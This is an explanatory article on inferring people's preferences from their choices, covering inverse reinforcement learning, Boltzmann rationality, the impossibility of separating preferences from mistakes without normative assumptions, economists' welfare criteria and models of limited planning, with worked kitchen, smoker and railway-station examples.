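# Inferring preferences from people who make mistakes, misjudge themselves or choose strategically

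## How preferences are inferred from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a goal, written as a score, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Economists use a one-step version of the idea, called revealed preference, to infer people's preferences from their choices. IRL deals with long sequences of decisions, as Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. Stuart Russell gave the problem its present name in 1998, though control engineers had worked on nearly the same problem since the 1960s. Engineers have since used IRL for navigation in Google Maps and for self-driving cars in heavy traffic, according to Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) in *Q-based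 Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The demonstrator is the person being observed. The learner is the system that infers the demonstrator's preferences and may then act on them.

### A decision problem in a kitchen

Someone stands in a kitchen with an empty cup. This situation is a state, and the things the person can do in it, such as making tea or grinding coffee beans, are actions. Grinding leads to a second state, in which the beans are ready and the person can brew coffee or make tea after all. A reward function assigns a number to each of these steps for this person. It might assign 3 to tea, 5 to coffee and −1 to grinding, which is a nuisance. A policy, such as "grind, then brew", is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

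Coffee arrives a step later than tea, so its reward is multiplied by the discount rate, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that is applied once for every step of waiting. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. With γ at 0.9, grinding has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, against 3 for tea, so a perfect planner grinds the beans. With γ at 0.7, the Q-value of grinding drops to 2.5, so a perfect planner with the same tastes makes tea.

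### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from the demonstrator's optimal behaviour. In Russell's 1998 statement of the problem, as Ramachandran and Amir (2007) describe it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner also has a record of what the demonstrator could perceive and a model of the environment. The learner in the kitchen therefore knows that grinding produces ground beans and that brewing produces coffee. It sees the person grind and brew, but it doesn't know the reward values of 3, 5 and −1.

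A learner could copy a person's coffee-making routine instead of inferring their reward function, but the routine would become useless once the person bought ready-ground coffee. A learner with the reward function can compute a new policy for the changed kitchen. Ramachandran and Amir argue for learning rewards on these grounds. The learner need not adopt the person's preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people every morning and should learn that they want coffee, without coming to want it for itself.

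Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, because it makes all policies equally good. Similarly, if coffee were worth 50 instead of 5, the person would still grind the beans. Their heuristic was to choose, from the reward functions that fit the behaviour, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

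Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidates. Their learner holds a probability for every possible reward function and revises those probabilities with Bayes' theorem:

P(reward | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward) × P(reward)

The left side is the posterior, what the learner believes after watching. The last factor is the prior, what it believed before. A designer can build knowledge into the prior, for instance that most states matter little and a few matter a lot. Ng and Russell's method is a special case. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, their method returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior, peaked at zero. A learner can act on its beliefs without settling on one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the average reward function, with each candidate weighted by its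 posterior probability.

Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for inferring a distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate, which would hide both: several reward functions fit even unlimited data, and real data are limited. Inferring the distribution takes a lot of computation, because a learner that starts from a candidate reward function has to solve the entire planning problem before it can check the candidate against the choices. Their method avoids this by estimating Q-values first and then calculating the reward from them by subtraction (for grinding, 3.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −1). It is the first Bayesian method to train from raw pixels, whereas most earlier ones worked only on small problems.

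### The Boltzmann formula

The middle factor, the probability of the choices given the reward, needs a behavioural model. This is the learner's assumption about the demonstrator's planner, meaning the process, errors included, that turns a reward function into a policy. (Choices alone do not reveal the planner and the reward together.) A model of perfect optimality is brittle: one slip by the demonstrator and the true reward function gets probability zero. The usual choice is therefore Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but no action is impossible:

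P(action) = exp(β × Q(action)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

Here β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of taking the best action approaches 1. In the kitchen example, with γ at 0.9, the person grinds beans on 62% of mornings if β is 1 and on 82% if β is 3. Mistakes that lose a lot of value are less common than those that lose little. Only differences between Q-values affect the probabilities, because a constant added to all of them cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

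Researchers have several justifications for the formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists a few, including that it satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which adding orange juice to a menu doesn't change the ratio of coffee choices to tea choices. The formula also gives the distribution that adds the least structure beyond certain constraints taken from the behaviour (the maximum-entropy distribution). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it by assuming that a person is content to come, on average, within some margin of the best option. The wider the margin, the lower the β. These justifications are not evidence that people choose this way. Ramachandran and Amir said they used the distribution because it fits their assumptions and "is easy to reason with".

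The Bayesian learner was tested on two simulated demonstrators that were not built to be Boltzmann-rational. One had not finished learning its task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian learner came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did and found better policies. Both demonstrators were nearly optimal, though, which made their rewards easier to infer.

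### How much one cup of coffee proves

The arithmetic is simpler at a café where coffee and tea are both ready, because each Q-value is then just the reward of the drink. The learner considers two equally likely hypotheses, that the person values coffee one unit more than tea or that they value tea one unit more than coffee.

Suppose the person takes coffee. A coffee lover does that with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), and a tea lover with probability 1 / (exp(β) + 1). These probabilities add up to one and the prior is even, so the posterior for "prefers coffee" equals the first expression, which is 0.73 if the learner assumes a β of 1 and 0.95 if it assumes a β of 3. The table adds two variations, one in which the person takes coffee three times in a row and one in which the learner's prior for "prefers coffee" is 0.2.

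| Assumed β | One coffee, even prior | Three coffees, even prior | One coffee, prior of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.83 |

Each coffee choice multiplies the odds by exp(β), so three coffee choices at a β of 1 are as strong evidence as one at a β of 3. With the sceptical prior, even which drink the learner thinks the person likes depends on the assumed β. The learner can't work out the right β from a single coffee choice.

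Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers have often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. They also prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If a tea drinker picks up the wrong cup, for example, a learner that assumes a β of 3 becomes 95% confident that the person prefers what is in it. They advise measuring β by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursue it, and guessing low where that isn't possible.

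### Ambiguities that mostly do no harm

Some of the degeneracy remains no matter how much data there is, but much of it doesn't matter. The simplest example is the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, because only their product enters the formula. If β is unknown, the scale therefore can't be inferred. But multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the scale isn't needed to pick a policy.

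Potential shaping also leaves choices unchanged, though the reason is less obvious. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s), with zero for states where the task is over, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′. Along any path, the additions cancel after discounting, except for the −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does next. All Q-values in a state therefore shift by the same amount.

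In the kitchen, let Φ be 2 for the state with ground beans and 0 elsewhere. Grinding is now worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, coffee is worth 3, and tea made after grinding is worth 1. The Q-value of grinding is 0.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, as before. Under the original rewards, the person dislikes grinding and loves coffee. Under the new ones, they rather enjoy grinding and like coffee less. No sequence of choices in that kitchen can distinguish the two reward functions. The difference doesn't matter for deciding what to do, but it does matter for claims about what the person enjoys.

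*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner that knows β and sees unlimited Boltzmann-rational choices in every state can determine the reward function, including its scale, only up to potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. For example, a coffee machine that works half the time might deliver outcomes worth 10 and 0, or 6 and 4. The average is 5 either way, so the choices are identical. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, potential shaping and redistribution.

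The rule holds as long as the environment stays fixed. If someone repairs the machine so that it always produces the better outcome, coffee is worth 10 under one account and 6 under the other, and we can't tell from the earlier choices which value is correct.

### Comparisons between two answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences, uses the same inference. People pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the picks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry: the probability of preferring the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and a β of 1, and the café customer's choice is an example of it.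 Jeon and colleagues apply the same Bayesian update to demonstrations, which are choices among everything the person could have done, and to comparisons, which are choices between two things on display. RLHF as usually practised keeps only the best-fitting reward function and drops the rest of the posterior. It also pools many raters, so it produces one score for people whose tastes may differ, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses.

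Oddly, the formula implies that comparisons from raters who sometimes make mistakes are, in theory, more informative than comparisons from raters who never do. Someone who takes coffee every time shows only that coffee is better, while someone who takes it 73% of the time also shows how much better, which is one unit if β is 1. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result, but warned that it depends heavily on unlimited data and on the errors following the Boltzmann form exactly.

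### What the formula takes for granted

People have habits and fixed biases, so they often repeat their mistakes. The Boltzmann formula instead treats each error as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the learner already knows that the commuter wants the shortest walk, the formula still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first, whereas a human observer would expect route A.

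A second assumption is that people know their own limits. The Q-value of grinding beans includes the value of the coffee that follows. A person who grinds the beans every morning but gets distracted and ends up with tea has wrongly predicted their own behavior. The formula has no term for such predictions, yet it contains the same mismatch, because it scores today's action as if every later action will be perfect while also allowing for errors in those later actions. The discrepancy is small for a nearly optimal demonstrator.

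The third assumption is that people ignore the observer. In standard IRL, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it, the demonstrator acts as if no robot existed. But a person who knows that a machine is learning from their morning routine might make coffee slowly and visibly to teach it, or try to mislead it by ordering something they don't want.

At that point the inference has become a game, and three terms from game theory help describe it. A type is the private fact about a demonstrator that the learner is trying to infer, such as being a coffee lover or a tea lover. A signal is an action that carries information about the type, because some types are more likely to take it than others. An equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for the demonstrator and one for the learner, where neither side could do better by changing only its own policy.

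## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

The Boltzmann formula gives the learner a planner before it sees any choices. Without the formula, the learner has to infer both what a person wants and how well they pursue it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't determine both, even if the learner predicts the person perfectly.

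Suppose a smoker lights up whenever she has cigarettes within reach, but says she wants to quit whenever anyone asks. Most people would conclude that she wants to quit and lacks the willpower. A cynic might conclude that she likes smoking and also likes to sound sensible. These explanations imply different ways to help her, but they predict the same behaviour.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, p(R) = π, and the learner observes only that policy. All of the smoker's biases, habits and lapses are part of p. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is her actual policy.

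The argument holds even if the learner knows the environment and her complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. Watching her for longer would therefore teach the learner nothing. Her statements don't separate preferences from mistakes either, because saying "I want to quit" is an action the policy already includes.

Theorem 1 of "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the policy. A smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to quit, wanting to smoke forty a day or wanting something unrelated to smoking. The theorem also states that if a planner can produce a policy at all, some reward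 function makes it do so, so a learner that assumes the wrong planner may still find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly.

Observing the person in other environments can narrow down milder ambiguities, such as those from potential shaping. But it won't necessarily separate preferences from mistakes, because an unknown planner can be as odd in the next environment as in the last.

The harm from a wrong guess can be measured as regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. Under this bound, whatever the learner does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the learner must decide whether to throw out the smoker's cigarettes. If her reward is 1 when they are gone and −1 when they are kept, keeping them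 gives a regret of 2. If her reward function is the reverse, throwing them out gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum, and no other rule has a better worst case.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar result about error rates. If two possible worlds would leave the same archive of observations but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of them. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't help, but reliable statements of preference, experiments or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can.

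### Three absurd explanations

Theorem 1 resembles the many "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which show that no method can succeed without assumptions. Researchers usually get around these by favouring simple hypotheses, so the theorem is not alarming by itself. A learner that favours simplicity would drop the navy theory, which is needlessly complicated, but the theory it chooses instead might also be wrong.

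Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. The first combines an indifferent planner, which produces the same policy whatever the reward function, with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third negates both parts of the second, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and whatever the person does earns −1. The table lists these pairs alongside the common-sense account of the smoker and its negation.

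| Planner | Reward function | What a learner would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to cravings | Quitting is good | Keep cigarettes away from her |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy | 1 for what she does, 0 otherwise | Keep her smoking, and keep her saying she wants to quit |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for what she does, 0 otherwise | Stop her smoking, and stop her saying she wants to quit |
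| Common-sense planner with its input negated | Quitting is bad | Bring her cigarettes |

Ordinary IRL has a solution similar to the greedy pair. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that in a standard Boltzmann-type model, the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities is itself a reward function that fits their choices. If the smoker had a cigarette on 90% of evenings, the learner could assign −0.11 to smoking and −2.30 to abstaining, and no amount of data would rule this out. This is potential shaping again, and it is harmless as long as the assumed planner is right and the environment stays the same. If the planner is wrong, the learner treats her lapses as preferences.

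### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A learner with a simplicity prior gives shorter explanations more probability, typically halving the probability for each extra bit of length.

Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's whole policy is a million bits long. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function produces that policy, and the instruction to do this is short, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The degenerate pairs are barely longer than that. The indifferent planner is the policy program plus a short instruction to ignore its input, and the zero reward function takes almost no code. The greedy pair is the policy program plus a check on whether an action is the one the policy would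 take and a loop that picks the action with the highest score, and the anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added.

The last row of the table raises a separate problem. It takes the common-sense pair, puts a minus sign in front of the reward function, and has the planner flip its input before using it. The policy is the same and the program is at most a few bits longer, but the reward function now implies that the smoker wants to go on smoking. Making the same two changes again restores the original pair, so simplicity gives no general reason to favour the version without the minus signs. If a learner gives the two reward functions equal weight and maximises its average reward function, the two cancel out and give it no guidance.

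Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If simplicity includes running time as well as length, the indifferent pair is still simple because it runs about as fast as the policy. The other two are also simple if the planner may read the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a learner could meet that requirement by explaining some of the smoker's situations with the indifferent pair and the rest with the greedy one.

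### How much of this is proved

Theorem 1 and the compatibility of the degenerate pairs hold whatever programming language is used, but the simplicity results depend on the language. In a language where the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a billion characters, Occam's razor would select the true pair. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In most applications of the razor, enough data eventually outweigh the constant, but here they never do because all compatible pairs predict the same data.

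The proofs therefore cover only "reasonable" languages, in which converting a compatible pair into a degenerate or negated one adds at most c bits, where c seems intuitively small. Nobody has settled which languages are reasonable, though a language that needed many bits to express a minus sign would be strange.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would endorse is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it has to contain a lot of detail about bias. For instance, it would have to specify why anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between people and within one person over time, and philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one. Armstrong's later *Preferences and biases, the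 information argument* condenses the case to the claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does.

This argument has a gap, because a pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Similarly, the laws of physics plus the initial state of the universe may be the shortest description of everything that happens. If the smoker's brain really contains a wish to quit and a mechanism that overrides it, describing those two things might be the shortest way to reproduce her behaviour, and nothing in the paper rules that out.

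But closing the gap would not help much, since the degenerate and negated pairs would score only a few bits worse than the true one. In physics, a rival theory with two cancelling minus signs is harmless, because people use the whole theory to make predictions. A learner built to help someone keeps only the reward function and discards the planner, so if it chose the negated pair, it would harm the person by pursuing the opposite of what they want.

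Some researchers have even dropped the reward function for the sake of parsimony. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains behaviour as the completion of patterns that people pick up from their society, and argues that this is simpler than positing a utility function for every context. On that view, the indifferent planner with zero reward is close to the truth, and the smoker smokes after dinner and says she wants to quit because both are customary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea that a reward function adequately represents human values.

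### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions. A normative assumption favours one pair of planner and reward function over another even though both produce the same policy. Observing behaviour cannot confirm the assumption, so in *Normative assumptions* Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of the person's reward function. A later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that a simple assumption can single out a very complex reward function.

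One obvious way to separate preferences from mistakes is to use the judgements people already share. Almost everyone regards anchoring as a mistake rather than a value, for example. A learner that adopted such judgements could immediately rule out the absurd explanations of the smoker's behaviour. In his post on the information argument, Armstrong suggests that if an AI understands human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and say that the research is roughly true. But people who agree about anchoring may still disagree about whether a man who has smoked contentedly for forty years, and talks of quitting every New Year, is making a mistake.

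Armstrong used a small example to test another candidate assumption, that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if it is the sword and unhappy if it is the phone. The assumption implies that they prefer the sword, but not that they are rational. They might want the sword, also want to lie about it, and be so bad at pursuing their goals that they tell the truth by accident.

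Observing more decisions helps here. If the person also goes out of their way to get the sword, the "bad at everything" planner no longer fits their behaviour, and any planner that is competent at getting swords but incompetent at lying is more complicated. Simplicity begins to help choose between explanations once the normative assumption is in place.

Regret is less reliable outside the example. People thank a formal relative for a present they dislike, and the smoker may say one thing to her doctor and another to her friends. The learner then has to work out when regret is sincere, and if the rules for that are complicated, the original difficulty returns. Armstrong suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine and assuming the answers are right. He also warns that relying on regret alone could produce a system that simply minimises regret.

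A third option is to watch people pursue a goal that the learner already knows, estimate how they plan, and use that estimate when the goal is unknown. Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β this way, and other researchers have trained more flexible models of the planner on such tasks. This approach assumes that people adopt the goal they were given and that they plan similarly elsewhere. The smoker might plan well when solving a puzzle for cash but badly in a bar.

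A more limited version fixes part of the reward function and assumes the planner. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves that if the learner knows the reward of one action in every state, and the person follows the assumed Boltzmann-type model, the rest of the reward function is uniquely determined. For the smoker, the learner would have to know how much she values doing nothing in each situation.

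How much the learner can infer depends heavily on what it assumes about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning to act well. If the learner assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero over time, it can infer their favourite action in each state but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can bound its error about the entire reward function. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of the value of every action, so this assumption poorly describes someone with limited abilities.

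### People seem to manage it anyway

People constantly infer each other's preferences, often correctly. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. He can infer this because people want most things for the sake of other things, such as health. Background knowledge also helps identify mistakes. If a man who hates anchovies takes a tin of them from a shelf, he probably mistook it for tuna.

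Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so if people agree about each other's preferences, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. De Font-Reaulx's method makes one such assumption, that people pursue what they value in a roughly sensible way given their beliefs. Successful predictions don't show that this assumption is correct, because the degenerate pairs predict behaviour equally well. The agreement is still encouraging for anyone building a system to learn preferences, because it suggests that there is a common set of assumptions to copy.

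It is unclear how to treat a preference that rests on an error. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they smoke only because they falsely believe it is harmless. Steinhardt and Evans give the case of a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences.

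Evidence from inside the head could help distinguish such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. Either she wants his money and trusts the odds, or she wants to flatter him by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are opposites. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. But brains have no labels, so we would still have to work out which part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning.

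Armstrong and Mindermann present the theorem as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, also applies Hume's point to value learning: the same choice might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and more behavioural data can't show which. But a whim and a commitment are different states of mind, so evidence beyond behaviour could, in principle, distinguish them. De Font-Reaulx treats all values as psychological facts of this kind. Even if we knew all these facts, Hume's point would still apply, because someone would have to decide whether the smoker's craving or her resolution should count.

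### How economists treat inconsistent choices

Economists face the same decision whenever they judge a policy by people's choices and those choices conflict. Suppose the smoker chooses on Sunday morning to have nicotine gum instead of cigarettes on Monday evening. When Monday evening comes and both are available, she takes a cigarette.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines welfare directly in terms of choice, which avoids the search for the smoker's true preferences. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if, under all ancillary conditions, the person never chooses y when x is available. Ancillary conditions are features of the situation, such as the timing or the default option, that may affect the choice but don't count towards welfare. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation has no cycles, and that every other criterion that never overrules a choice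 makes fewer distinctions. For the smoker, the relation doesn't rank gum against cigarettes. If she had picked cigarettes on Sunday too, it would have ranked cigarettes higher, no matter what she said about quitting.

Bernheim and Rangel would get more verdicts by discarding choices in which the person misunderstood the options, and they accept evidence of misunderstanding from psychology and neuroscience. For example, visitors to London who step into traffic after looking the wrong way aren't choosing to be run over. They argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction around cues associated with the drug. If the cigarettes on the table were such a cue, the smoker's choice on Monday evening would be disqualified and the one on Sunday morning would stand. In this framework, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that contradicts choices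 made in sound ones.

They don't think asking the smoker which of her choices should count would settle the matter, because her answer would be another choice made away from temptation, like the one on Sunday. The rule for discarding choices is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though it also requires evidence.

Rubinstein and Salant (2011), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has a true ranking and that a specified process distorts it. Their distortion function lists the rankings that a person might display for each true ranking, so it plays the role of a planner. In one example, a person looks through options a, b and c in alphabetical order. On Mondays they choose c if it is available and a otherwise. On Fridays they choose a if it is available and c otherwise. If the person takes the first option that is good enough,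 and their standards are higher on Mondays, then only c meets Monday's standard, while a and c both meet Friday's. The true ranking is therefore c, then a, then b.

The two approaches can even lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose someone ranks four options as c > b > a > d on one occasion and as d > b > a > c on another. They put b above a both times, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion favours b. Rubinstein and Salant add the assumption that anyone who reverses two options also reverses everything between them in their true ranking. Only two true rankings then fit the data, c > a > b > d and d > a > b > c, and both put a above b.

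An assumed distortion function is partly testable because data can refute it, but data can't show which of two functions is correct if both fit. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) presents a similar model, which assumes that a deliberate system and a second cognitive system act together. The model recovers the deliberate ranking from how the odds of choosing one option over another change when a third is added to the menu. A person may more often choose the option they rank lower on reflection, so choice frequencies can be a misleading guide to welfare.

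Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the assumption behind much of this work that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that errors distort the person's behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel's basic criterion doesn't require such an agent, but it can't determine whether the smoker should take the gum.

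## Models of limited planning, attention, memory and belief

A learner can assume that a person has a specific limit, such as a short planning horizon or a poor memory, and infer from behaviour how severe that limit is, instead of treating every mistake as random noise. In the kitchen, a person who looks only one step ahead compares −1 for grinding beans with 3 for tea, and makes tea every morning however much they like coffee. Under the Boltzmann formula, a learner can explain such a regular habit only as a preference for tea. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to most models of how people infer each other's goals, which allow for noise in single actions but not for mistaken plans or goals.

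### Running a planner forwards and backwards

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) set out the general method in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. A forward planner takes a decision problem and parameters, such as a reward function, a discount rate and any biases, and returns behaviour. An inverse planner infers the parameters from behaviour. The designer fixes some parameters, and the learner infers the rest. Standard IRL infers only the reward function, but a designer could instead fix the reward function and infer the bias.

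Jarrett and colleagues also split the person's policy into a recognition policy, which turns what the person observes into a belief, and a decision policy, which turns that belief into an action. Someone who would rather have coffee but makes tea may not have noticed the beans (a failure of recognition), or may have noticed them but not planned as far ahead as brewing them (a failure of decision).

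Running the inverse planner and then the forward planner gives the closest match to the person's behavior within the assumed family of planners. Jarrett and colleagues call this a projection. The learner gets a closest match even if the assumed family is wrong. Choosing the family is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### A near kiosk and a distant café

A traveller in a railway station wants coffee. She can turn left to a kiosk just around the corner or right to a café reached through branching passages with many dead ends, and she turns left.

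Suppose the learner considers two reward functions. In one, the café is worth 2 and the kiosk 1, and in the other the values are swapped. Most travellers like the café better, so the learner starts out 80% confident that she does too. Walking doesn't reduce her reward, and β is 3.

If the learner assumes that she knows every route, a left turn is strong evidence that she prefers the kiosk, because a café lover would turn left only 5% of the time. Suppose instead that she can explore only a few passages in her head before she has to move, enough to find the kiosk but not the café. The right turn then seems to lead nowhere, and she will almost certainly turn left whichever she prefers. The last row of the table is for a learner that considers both kinds of search equally likely.

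| Assumed search | Café lover turns left | Kiosk lover turns left | Learner's confidence that she prefers the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5% | 95% | 17% |
| Short | 95% | 99.8% | 79% |
| Unknown | 50% | 98% | 67% |

Two learners can draw opposite conclusions from the same left turn and so help her in opposite ways. One that assumes a complete search would direct her to a kiosk at the next station, while one that assumes a short search would tell her to turn right.

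The learner in the last row also becomes 81% confident that her search is short. Suppose it later sees her in an open hall, where the kiosk and the café are both in view and the walk to each is as long as before, and she goes to the café. The learner is now 98% confident that she prefers the café and 94% confident that her search is short.

A Boltzmann learner can't use this contrast, because its formula depends on each option's value and not on how hard the option is to find. If she went to the café ten times in the hall and to the kiosk ten times in the passages, the best-fitting β would be 0. The learner would model her choices as random, although they are completely regular.

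### Limited computation

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) use a similar example, with two stars in a maze, to introduce a general method in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. An inference budget is the amount of computation a person does before acting, such as the number of steps they look ahead. For each decision, the model draws a budget from a distribution specific to that person or group, runs a search until the budget is used up, and chooses an action based on what the search has found. The probability of an action is therefore an average over budgets:

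P(action) = sum over budgets b of P(b | person) × P(action | reward function, b)

The learner sees only the actions. It adjusts the reward function and the budget distribution together to find the combination that best explains them.

Repeating the search for every possible budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. Searching 20 steps ahead also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps, so one run covers all 20 budgets.

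Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated walkers that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits of different value. The learner recovered these numbers almost perfectly, whereas the β of a fitted Boltzmann model did not differ significantly between the walkers. Although the data came from the same model the learner assumed, which is the ideal case, it predicted only 44% of moves in new positions. Jacob and colleagues attribute the errors to wrongly inferred exit values, so a learner may correctly infer how far someone looks ahead and still misjudge what they want.

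The other two tests used human data. In a colour game, a speaker sees three patches and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker might call the patch purple, but a speaker who thinks about the listener might call it blue because another patch is also purple. The budget is the number of steps of this reasoning, and the learner must infer which patch the speaker meant. The data cover 46,994 rounds of the game. In chess, the goal is known, and the budget is the number of steps for which the player expands the search tree before moving.

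The table compares the budget model's accuracy with that of a rival model. For mazes and colours, the rival is a Boltzmann model. For chess, it is a model that varies how much players rely on habitual moves instead of search.

| Test | Budget model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
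| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess, games grouped by time limit | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The large advantage in the mazes almost disappears with real people. The colour game was the only test where the learner had to work out what a real person meant, and even a model that did not reason about the listener scored 83.3% on it.

The inferred budgets are more impressive than the predictions. In chess, they rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The effect of time is good evidence that the budget measures something real, because the clock limits how long a player can think. In the colour game, the weakest players appear to be purely literal, while stronger ones sometimes reason about the listener.

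### Limited attention

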